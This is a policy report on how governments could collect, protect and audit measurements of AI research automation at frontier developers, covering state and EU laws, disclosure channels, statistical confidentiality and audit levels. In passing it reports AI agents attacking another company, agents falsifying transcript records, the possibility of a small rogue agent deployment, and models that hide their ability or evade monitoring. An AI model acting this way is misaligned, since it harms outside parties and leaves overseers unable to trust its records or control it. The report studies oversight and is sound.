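Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she found the original too broad and not specific enough, and that the amendments bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

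The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes most of its definitions, and its requirement for summaries of risk from internal use, from SB 53. The company in the example would not have to file anything under it in December. From January, it would have to send New York much the same summary as it sends California, and could also leave out the 70%.

New York will have somewhat more control over what it receives. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the state's agreement. The new Department of Financial Services office that runs the system may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. It can also consider further reporting requirements to improve safety and transparency, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that it has rulemaking authority. New York could therefore ask for measurements of research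 automation without a new statute.

The law also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, but this covers only addresses, owners and contact details, not research. The law has no whistleblower section like California's. Its confidentiality clause seems to contain a drafting error, because it exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Developers' lawyers will probably notice the error, though other exemptions might protect the same material.

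| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Regular report | Model Report, with six-monthly updates for the most capable models on sale (with exceptions) | Summary of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | The same |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
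| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The fines differ much more than the duties. For a developer with $40 billion in annual sales, the EU's maximum would be $1.2 billion, while California's maximum for one violation would be about $1 million, or 13 minutes' revenue. A developer that cared only about money might pay California's fine rather than reveal something valuable. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent in California than the fine.

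### What counts as an incident?

The company might have to report much sooner if one of its agents went wrong. But Fist and colleagues found that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' summer attack on outside companies.

Most of the incidents that the two states define involve death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale described above. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. An agent could therefore corrupt months of research without causing a reportable incident.

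The EU's Code goes further, requiring signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such breaches explicitly include cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights. Reports must explain the chain of events, and later ones must analyse the root cause. Where the Act applies, the AI Office could therefore learn a good deal about how a company supervises its research agents, but only after a serious incident.

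### US federal law

President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on the training, security and safety testing of the largest models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Fist and colleagues recount that the government used this law in January 2024 to collect information privately. The government proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

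President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the rule had survived, officials would have learned which large models a company was training, but probably not whether people or agents had designed the experiments.

Congress has not passed a replacement, and the testing agreements with CAISI are voluntary. Of the bills pending in August, the AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering the invented case. It would require reports on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. That might not include agents that design experiments because researchers told them to.

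Federal action could also weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

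Securities law is the only federal route through which the finding might become public. Listed companies must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would think important, and so must Anthropic in its share filing. The disclosure would have to be public, but a general statement that AI now does much of the company's research could be enough.

### The UK

Britain has no statute that requires developers to report on frontier models, so the company in the example would not have to tell the UK government about its finding. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to legislate requirements for developers of the most powerful models. In March 2025, Lord Holmes reintroduced a private member's bill that would have created an AI authority, but such bills seldom pass without government support. AISI could ask the company about its finding but could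 not require an answer, because it has only voluntary agreements to rely on.

### Which measurements does the law reach?

Most reporting duties in the EU, California and New York arise from a release, a risk assessment or an accident. Research automation can advance a long way without any of these, as in the example. The table sorts the main measurements by how far the law requires developers to report them.

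| Measurement | Legal reach | Where it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents involving research agents | Direct | Incident reports, though the two states require severe harm or a large increase in risk |
| Use of a released model to develop other models | Direct, but in words only | EU Model Report |
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Direct, if the developer uses them to assess a covered risk | Full results in the EU Model Report; summaries in the two states' release reports |
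| Pace of capability progress | Indirect | Thresholds in the developer's own framework; EU forecasts of risk tiers |
| Share of agents' mistakes that people and monitors catch | Indirect | Assessments of risk from internal use |
| Task-by-task ratings of automation | Indirect | The same assessments, if the developer chooses to rely on them |
| Agent hours, tokens and spending | None | |
| Researchers' time, headcount and productivity surveys | None | |
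| Division of computing power between research, training and customers | None | |

No law directly requires developers to report several measurements that would help explain why progress had sped up. Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics that governments could collect in confidence: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes on capital rather than people. Of these, developers have a direct duty to report only serious incidents. The AI Office could request the other three metrics from a developer under its existing powers if the Act covers the model, and New York's new office could consider requiring them by regulation from January.

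## How could the measurements be shared without being published?

A developer that does not want to publish a measurement could still report it to a regulator in confidence, show it to an outside assessor or add it to an industry total. The best choice depends largely on what a rival could learn from the measurement, which Chan and colleagues call its sensitivity. They rated their fourteen metrics on sensitivity and on how feasible each would be to collect.

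| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Low |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| AI alone compared with humans and with mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
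| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Capital share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents in which AI subverts research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
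| List of actions that AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Division of computing power | Moderate to high | High |

Staff surveys are not very sensitive, because the answers are subjective and a rival could learn little from them. Companies with impressive results may even publish them to attract recruits. A breakdown of a company's computing power is far more revealing, since it shows how much the company has and how productively it does research. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing even the amount they used for pretraining. A record of AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run, would expose the company's strategy.

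Some sensitive data is easy to collect. Companies already track computing power closely to control costs, so they would mainly need software to label each job. Data on high-stakes decisions is harder to collect, because somebody has to define which decisions count. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to the approval process that companies already use for major training runs.

Sensitivity also depends on the level of detail. A company could safely announce that its agents need approval to change production code, but a full list of permissions would show an intruder which actions an agent can take unchecked. Each rating is a judgement supported by a few sentences of reasoning, and nobody has measured how much these disclosures would harm a company.

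### Four metrics for governments

Chan and colleagues want governments to collect four of these metrics in confidence: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the division of computing power and the capital share. All four are at least moderately sensitive, so companies might not publish them for a long time.

For each major decision, staff would record how people supervised the AI and whether it proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. An incident report would cover what the AI tried to do, how the company found out and how much damage the AI did or could have done. It would also include an assessment of whether the AI was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

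The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75%. The next year it spends $18 billion on computing and the same $2 billion on the rest, and the share rises to 90%. Agents may have taken over more of the work, or the company may have paid for a larger training run. A breakdown of how the company used its computing power would help show which happened. If most of the extra $12 billion went to running agents inside the company, automation is the more likely explanation.

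Even a complete set of figures could fail to show the most important change, because automating the last bottleneck could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics. Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened.

### Six ways to pass on a figure

Suppose a developer finds that its own agents now use 40% of its research computing power, up from 15% a year earlier. It could report this in at least six ways.

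| Channel | What the regulator learns | What can leak | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | The 40%, when everyone else does | The figure goes to every rival by design | The developer, or a legislature that compels it |
| Confidential report | The 40%, and details too sensitive to publish | Anything the agency holds | A legislature or agency with the power to ask, and officials who can interpret the answer |
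| Industry-wide aggregate | The industry figure, and each company's only if the regulator compiles it | A large company's figure, by subtraction | A body that sets common definitions and collects the data |
| Threshold notice | Nothing yet, if the threshold is 50% | Only that a company has crossed the line | The regulator sets the threshold and the developer reports crossing it |
| Delayed publication | The 40% at once if the developer also files it privately, otherwise only after the delay | An old figure | Whoever sets the delay |
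| Trusted third party | Whatever the assessor passes on | The assessor's notes and copies | The developer gives access, and somebody pays and vets the assessor |

A threshold notice is the least expensive option and reveals the least. But until it arrives, the regulator cannot tell a company at 15% from one at 49%, or one that is rising quickly from one that has levelled off. This makes it a poor way to follow a trend, though it suits events that call for an immediate response.

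Confidential reports can give a regulator far more information, but they help only if it acts on them. American bank supervisors examine banks' private records and keep their criticisms secret, partly because publishing them could start a bank run. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The Fed had spotted many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time. Investors who might have pressed the bank to change could not see the findings.

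Aviation has a better record with a trusted third party. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake about six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached all the pilots who needed it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a system for reporting such close calls. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

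The aviation system cannot show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. It would also be harder to copy in AI, because removing names would protect a developer, one of perhaps five, much less than it protects a pilot, one of many thousands. An account of an agent that tampered with a particular kind of training run might identify the company even without its name. The most useful part of NASA's example is that the body collecting people's reports of their own mistakes was not the one that could punish them.

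When METR acted as this kind of third party at Anthropic, the company decided what to redact. A law could instead require the assessor to give the regulator an unredacted version.

Delayed publication works best alongside a private report. The Federal Reserve publishes the names of banks that borrow from its emergency lending facility, but only about two years later, when the news is unlikely to start a run. A much shorter delay might be enough in AI. Token use by OpenAI's researchers grew tenfold between July and November 2026, by one reading of the company's charts, so a rival could have learned little about November use from a July figure. That figure would also have been little help to an official who had to make a decision in November.

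### Why a total can expose the largest company

An industry total can roughly reveal one company's figure to a competitor, even though it names nobody. Suppose four companies tell a statistical agency that they use 60,000, 30,000, 6,000 and 4,000 chips to run research agents, and the agency publishes only the total of 100,000. The second-largest company can subtract its own 30,000 and learn that the other three use 70,000 between them. The largest therefore uses at most 70,000, which is about 17% above its true figure of 60,000.

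Two simple safety rules would not catch this. One requires every published figure to include data from at least three companies, and this total includes four. Another blocks any total in which one company accounts for more than, say, 90%, and here the largest accounts for 60%.

sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, part of a European handbook on statistical confidentiality, recommends the *p*% rule, which tests for this kind of subtraction. Call the total *X* and the two largest contributions *x*₁ and *x*₂. The second company's estimate of the largest is *X* − *x*₂. The total is unsafe to publish if this estimate is too high by less than *p*% of the true value:

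*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

In the example, the left side is 100 − 60 − 30 = 10. If *p* is 20, the right side is 12, so the agency must not publish the total. If *p* is 10, the right side is 6 and the agency may publish.

The agency has to keep *p* secret because a company that knew it could estimate a competitor's protected figure more closely. Suppose the agency published the total and everyone knew that *p* was 15. The second company would then know that its estimate of 70 was at least 15% too high, so the largest company could have no more than 70 / 1.15, or about 60.9.

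Someone with inside knowledge of several companies could make an even closer estimate. A consultant who had worked for the second- and third-largest could subtract both their figures from the total and find that the largest had at most 64, which is within 7% of the true figure. A more detailed table creates another problem. If the agency published the industry's total computing power and the amounts used for training and for serving customers, a reader could work out the amount for research agents by subtraction, even if the agency left it blank. To prevent this, the agency would have to leave a second figure blank.

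Totals are much safer when companies are of similar size. If each of the four had 25, each could work out only that its largest rival had at most 75, three times the true figure. The agency cannot count on similar sizes in AI, where a few companies do most of the leading research and one may pull ahead. A company that expects a rival to work out its figure may also refuse to answer or report inaccurately, which sdcTools lists as a reason for protecting such data.

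Even a safe total would not show how the companies compare, which may be what a regulator most wants to know. A total of 100 could come from four companies at the same stage or from one far ahead of the rest. It could also combine figures that aren't comparable, if one company counts agents that review code and another does not. Aggregates would be a poor substitute for each company's figures, but they could give the public a rough idea of the trend while officials saw the individual data.

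### Who would report what to whom?

Early proposals for monitoring AI avoided companies' private data. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted governments to track progress continuously, using published research and tests of products that any customer could buy. They specifically ruled out privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. They warned that without such monitoring, governments would make hurried laws after unpleasant surprises and industry would fund measurement schemes to suit its own interests.

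Their approach cannot reveal what a company does with models it has not released. Under later proposals, companies would disclose more. In *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a comment to the US government on its plans for AI, METR suggested asking leading developers how their research spending divides between computing and labour. This measure is close to the capital share that Chan and colleagues later proposed. METR wanted the government to encourage companies to publish such data in ways that protect privacy. It also suggested requiring developers to notify the government of training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability.

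METR also proposed using federal surveys, one of which asks tens of thousands of firms about AI every two weeks. These surveys could show how far research is being automated across the economy, and statistical agencies already have experience protecting businesses' answers. The surveys would be less useful for tracking leading AI developers, because there are so few of them that an agency might have to suppress the result to protect their answers.

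OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) is the most detailed plan any developer has offered, and it combines three of the channels. Companies would publish reports on how they track progress towards recursive self-improvement, share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, and undergo periodic checks by CAISI-certified assessors, whose findings would go to CAISI.

The mandatory public tracking that OpenAI called for in September may be less strict than it sounds. Under the June plan, companies could redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, and OpenAI did not define which measurements would be appropriate to share. A company might therefore satisfy the law by publishing agent hours and withholding the causes and bottlenecks, much as developers do now. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. If it replaced California's and New York's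 confidential summaries with something weaker, regulators would receive less information.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for presenting its obligations as a list when they are really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. This seems largely right, since an assessor cannot check a measurement until somebody has agreed how to take it, and CAISI cannot certify assessors without expert staff. Although OpenAI proposed building up CAISI before giving it new duties, CAISI had no permanent leader as of November, so even that first step was some way off.

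Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, propose giving the centre at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current budget. They also propose placing some of its staff inside AI companies, where they could learn directly about major research projects and internal deployments. An official on site might notice a change that the reporting forms did not cover.

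Fist and colleagues want companies to publish many measurements, including how capable their internal models are compared with their public ones, how often people intervene in each type of task, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI. They argue that the public interest in this information outweighs commercial concerns, and that most leading companies in the US and China probably already know the general technical facts. But they oppose a legal duty to publish any of it. They would limit legal requirements to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

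A voluntary system is least likely to produce the figures that matter most. In the disclosure model, the developers that have automated the most stay silent when they expect a penalty. Fist and colleagues hope that employees and industry bodies will press companies to be more open. This pressure may help, but companies can resist it most easily when the numbers are most alarming.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, gives Congress a narrower option. According to Fist and colleagues, developers would periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summary would resemble what California already collects, and both could leave out any measurement of automation.

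A law could combine these ideas by setting disclosure rules for each measurement according to its sensitivity rating. It could require companies to publish test scores and staff surveys, including the survey questions, and make the capital share public after six months or a year. Companies would report their division of computing power and their record of high-stakes decisions only to the regulator, and a third party could collect reports of subversion by AI. Companies would keep their most valuable secrets from rivals, and the regulator would no longer have to rely on voluntary disclosure.

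### When rivals share data with each other

Companies could also exchange measurements directly, for example to agree on common definitions or warn each other about a failure of oversight. In the US, this raises a problem under antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from sharing safety information even when sharing it is clearly beneficial.

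Data on research automation is especially awkward to share because it shows how fast each company is moving. If companies secretly agreed to slow down, each would be tempted to cheat, and the others could catch it by checking regular figures on its agents and experiments. The same figures could support a legitimate safety agreement, so a court might have to decide how the companies intended to use them.

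Even public statements in favour of cooperation can prompt an antitrust claim. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leading figures at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on behalf of paying users nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers argue that these statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

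Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies do not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. The subscribers' complaint is about the alleged private deal, and Fortune reports that they do not object to companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. The complaint does not concern an exchange of measurements, but lawyers who have read it may advise against one.

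Companies had clearer guidance until 2023, when US antitrust agencies withdrew their description of a "safety zone" for exchanging information in health care, which firms in other industries also relied on. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to draw on at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it. The four companies in the chip example would have failed the requirements on both number and size, and even four companies of equal size would have been too few.

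The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, called for a safe harbour covering cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The investment firm a16z (2026) wanted one for AI benchmarking, evaluation and information about misuse, but said that sharing forward-looking plans for innovation should remain "highly suspect". Several antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* also wanted the old safe harbours back, and one said it helps to have clear rules to cite when advising clients.

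The distinction a16z draws between past results and future plans would be a sensible place to start. Knowing how often reviewers missed errors last year could help every company improve its oversight, and it reveals little about what any of them will do next. Rivals who saw how a company planned to divide its computing power next year would learn how hard it meant to compete. If each company reports separately to a regulator, it can hand over both kinds of figure without showing either to a competitor.

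OpenAI does not intend to wait for new guidance. Lehane (2026) wrote for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that it would work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. He published this nine days before the subscribers sued.

### Leaks, burden and power

Each new recipient of confidential data is another place it can leak from. Suppose five bodies hold a company's figures: the EU's AI Office, California, New York, a federal agency and an outside assessor. If each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing one secure system or by inspecting the most sensitive records at the company without taking copies.

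Staff can also take information with them when they change jobs. A regulator needs people who understand AI research, and most of them have worked for a developer or could easily get a job at one. OpenAI proposes that experienced AI researchers work temporarily in government. One of them might study a rival's bottlenecks for a year and then return to the industry with that knowledge. A ban on working for a competitor for some months afterwards would help, but would also make the job harder to fill.

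The reporting burden seems easier to manage. Lehane would limit federal requirements to the few well-resourced companies that develop the most capable models, leaving out startups. Those companies can calculate a capital share with routine accounting. Tracking high-stakes decisions would take more work, and answering five authorities that each define "research" differently could take even more. Common definitions would save companies effort and let regulators compare the answers.

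Confidential reporting also gives power to the few people who see the data. An official who knows which company is ahead could favour it with contracts, put pressure on it or pass the information to friends. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies, and they generally prefer public disclosure. Lehane argues that a public framework would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading developers largely set their own rules today. Both concerns are reasonable, since a system that reduces companies' power can give officials too much.

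A fixed date for publication would limit how long officials had exclusive knowledge. It would also give them a reason to act, because the public would eventually read any warning they ignored. Investors in Silicon Valley Bank learned of its 31 unresolved supervisory findings only after it had failed.

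## How could a regulator check what it is told?

A regulator that receives confidential figures may be the only outsider who sees them, so nobody else will notice if they are misleading. A developer can mislead without lying, because most measures of research automation can be calculated in several reasonable ways and the company can choose the one that gives the most convenient result.

### Misleading without a false number

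Suppose a company adds 100,000 lines of code to its systems in March. Agents wrote 60,000 of them, which nobody changed afterwards. Agents drafted another 25,000, which people edited, and people wrote the last 15,000 themselves. The "AI-written" share is 60% if the term means that AI did all the writing, or 85% if it means that AI wrote the first draft.

By September the three figures are 50,000, 42,000 and 8,000. The narrow share has fallen to 50%, while the broad share has risen to 92%. The company could truthfully tell a regulator that AI's share is falling and tell investors that it is rising.

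A company can choose its baseline in the same way. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Even a neutral analyst has to make such choices. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks. Most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so a developer could have reported 1.1 and defended it.

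An easy test set can hide progress. If a model improves from 96% to 98% on routine coding and from 20% to 40% on open-ended research, a company that reports only the coding result will make it seem that little has changed. A company can also stop reporting a measure once the results look bad and say the measure is outdated, which will often be true.

Test scores also depend on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it good tools and enough attempts. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and used only simple scaffolds. METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. A developer that wanted a low score could stop early, and an outsider might not be able to tell. When METR later assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on what OpenAI told it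 about elicitation and training.

Some errors are probably innocent. METR found that Anthropic, in its February 2026 risk report, had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey covered 20 people, so each answer counted for five percentage points. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary could not have spotted the mistake.

### What each check can catch

A regulator would have to start with definitions, because the other checks compare claims with evidence, and that requires precise claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people now enthusiastic about auditing are skipping this step, since AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could prove or disprove. For research automation, a regulator could fix the definition of "AI-written", the baseline period and the test set in advance. It could also require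 a company that adopts a new measure to keep reporting the old one for a year.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | Convenient wording, baselines and test sets; measures that disappear | False data entered under the right definition |
| Rerunning tests | Cherry-picked or miscalculated scores | How staff use the model in practice; a model that hides its ability |
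| Sampling logs | Common failures, or work in the wrong category | Rare events; anything the logs omit or get wrong |
| Computing and spending records | Large undeclared training runs or groups of agents | Whether people or agents chose the experiments |
| Interviews with staff | Gaps between written policy and practice | What staff do not know or would rather not say |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Mistakes that nobody inside has noticed; secrets that very few people know |
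| Resident auditors | Changes between one report and the next | Whatever the company keeps from them; problems they have grown used to |

The value of sampling logs depends on how common the problem is. Suppose 1% of a company's agent sessions contain a failure that the company did not report. An auditor who reads 300 sessions at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If one session in 10,000 contains such a failure, the chance drops to about 3%. Random sampling would therefore work well for checking how a company classifies its code, but it would probably miss a rare problem such as sabotage.

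The auditor, not the company, has to draw the sample. The logs also have to be accurate, and agents can make them inaccurate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts from one incident at OpenAI, agents had deliberately made the record show false results. The examples the investigators saw were easy to notice, and the investigators found no case in which an agent had altered the original source of the transcripts.

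Computing records are harder to fake, because the chips physically exist and somebody pays for them. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for research and reports that agents use 15,000, training runs 50,000 and its staff's own experiments 20,000. That leaves 15,000 unexplained. If agents are using those too, their share is 30%, not 15%, but they might also be idle or broken. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a gap could mean the company does not fully understand its own activities or is trying to mislead the auditor.

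Even complete accounts would not show who had the idea for an experiment, so a regulator would need to combine them with other evidence. Chan and colleagues recommend combining all their metrics because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. If a company reported little use of agents while its research spending tripled and its headcount stayed the same, a regulator would have good reason to ask what the company had spent the extra money on.

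Interviews can suggest explanations that no one thought to measure. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. An auditor who interviewed only one or two of them could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

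Whistleblowers may be the best defence against a company that falsifies its records, since falsification usually takes several people. Brundage and colleagues propose protected reporting channels and, at the highest level of scrutiny, cash rewards for disclosing hidden computing power. But a researcher who knows only that a figure is misleading might hesitate to report it, because it may not be clear that the company has broken any law.

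Resident auditors could also test claims about human oversight. A company can rate its AI as "leading" a task even if the person who approves the output does not understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which a resident auditor picks a piece of finished work, such as a change to a training recipe, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but would not have to explain why the resulting model acts as it does. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could show they understood it.

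### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine most of these checks in a scheme that gives private auditors access to confidential information. They want auditors to examine a whole company, because a favourable finding about its best-known product may not apply to a riskier model that only its staff use. The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors rely less on trust at the higher levels.

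| Level | Length | Access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; staff | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
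| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, detailed computing accounts, any process or relevant employee | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

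Auditors could already work at AAL-1 when the scheme appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

A regulator would need at least AAL-2 to check figures on research automation. An AAL-1 auditor mostly tests one model and accepts the company's statements without checking them, so it could confirm a benchmark score but not the share of experiments that agents design. An AAL-2 auditor could compare that share with logs, computing records and interviews. It would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving it, which seems reasonable if the company picks flattering definitions but risky if it keeps false records.

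### What METR has seen inside the companies

METR's work in 2026 is the closest thing to a trial of this kind of auditing. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast they were progressing. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

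The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant. Any company could also have left partway through without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew before the other four finished.

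METR says it accepted these terms because it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A regulator with legal powers would need less tact, and such comparisons would be one of the main things it wanted.

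In August, METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's opening statement, which says that two METR staff and Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. The company let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

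The investigation's main limit was its scope. The investigators looked almost entirely at one week in July, although related behaviour had begun in May and OpenAI's systems remained compromised after that week. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of its internal investigation and planned repairs. If a company decides what investigators may examine, they can report nearly everything they see and still leave the most important questions unanswered.

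Anthropic's terms for independent evaluators changed during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but did not redact anything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". For its assessment of research acceleration, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

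This access helped METR catch a misleading statement that contained no false numbers. METR judged that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The assessment still fell short of AAL-2. METR did not request or receive the chance to test unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

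### When does honesty pay?

Checks can also discourage misreporting before it happens. Let *G* be what a company gains from a misleading report, *p* the chance that the regulator detects it and *F* the penalty. A company that cares only about money will report honestly if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a misleading report would save a company $100 million, perhaps by delaying costly safeguards, and the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting it. To make misreporting unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed $100 million / 0.2 = $500 million. If the company also lost the savings when caught, the condition would become *p* × (*F* + *G*) > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain. A penalty above $400 million would then be enough.

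California's maximum penalty of $1 million would not deter such a company even if detection were certain. The EU's maximum penalty, which is $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in annual sales, would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 8% and the company expected to pay the full amount.

Detecting a misleading figure is also easier than proving that the company broke a rule. In the code example, the company could argue that its narrow definition of "AI-written" was reasonable. If the regulator noticed 20% of such cases but could prove only half of them, the chance of a penalty would be 10% and the necessary fine would be $1 billion. A fixed definition would leave the company much less room for that argument, so a given fine would deter more. It would also make the reports easier to compare.

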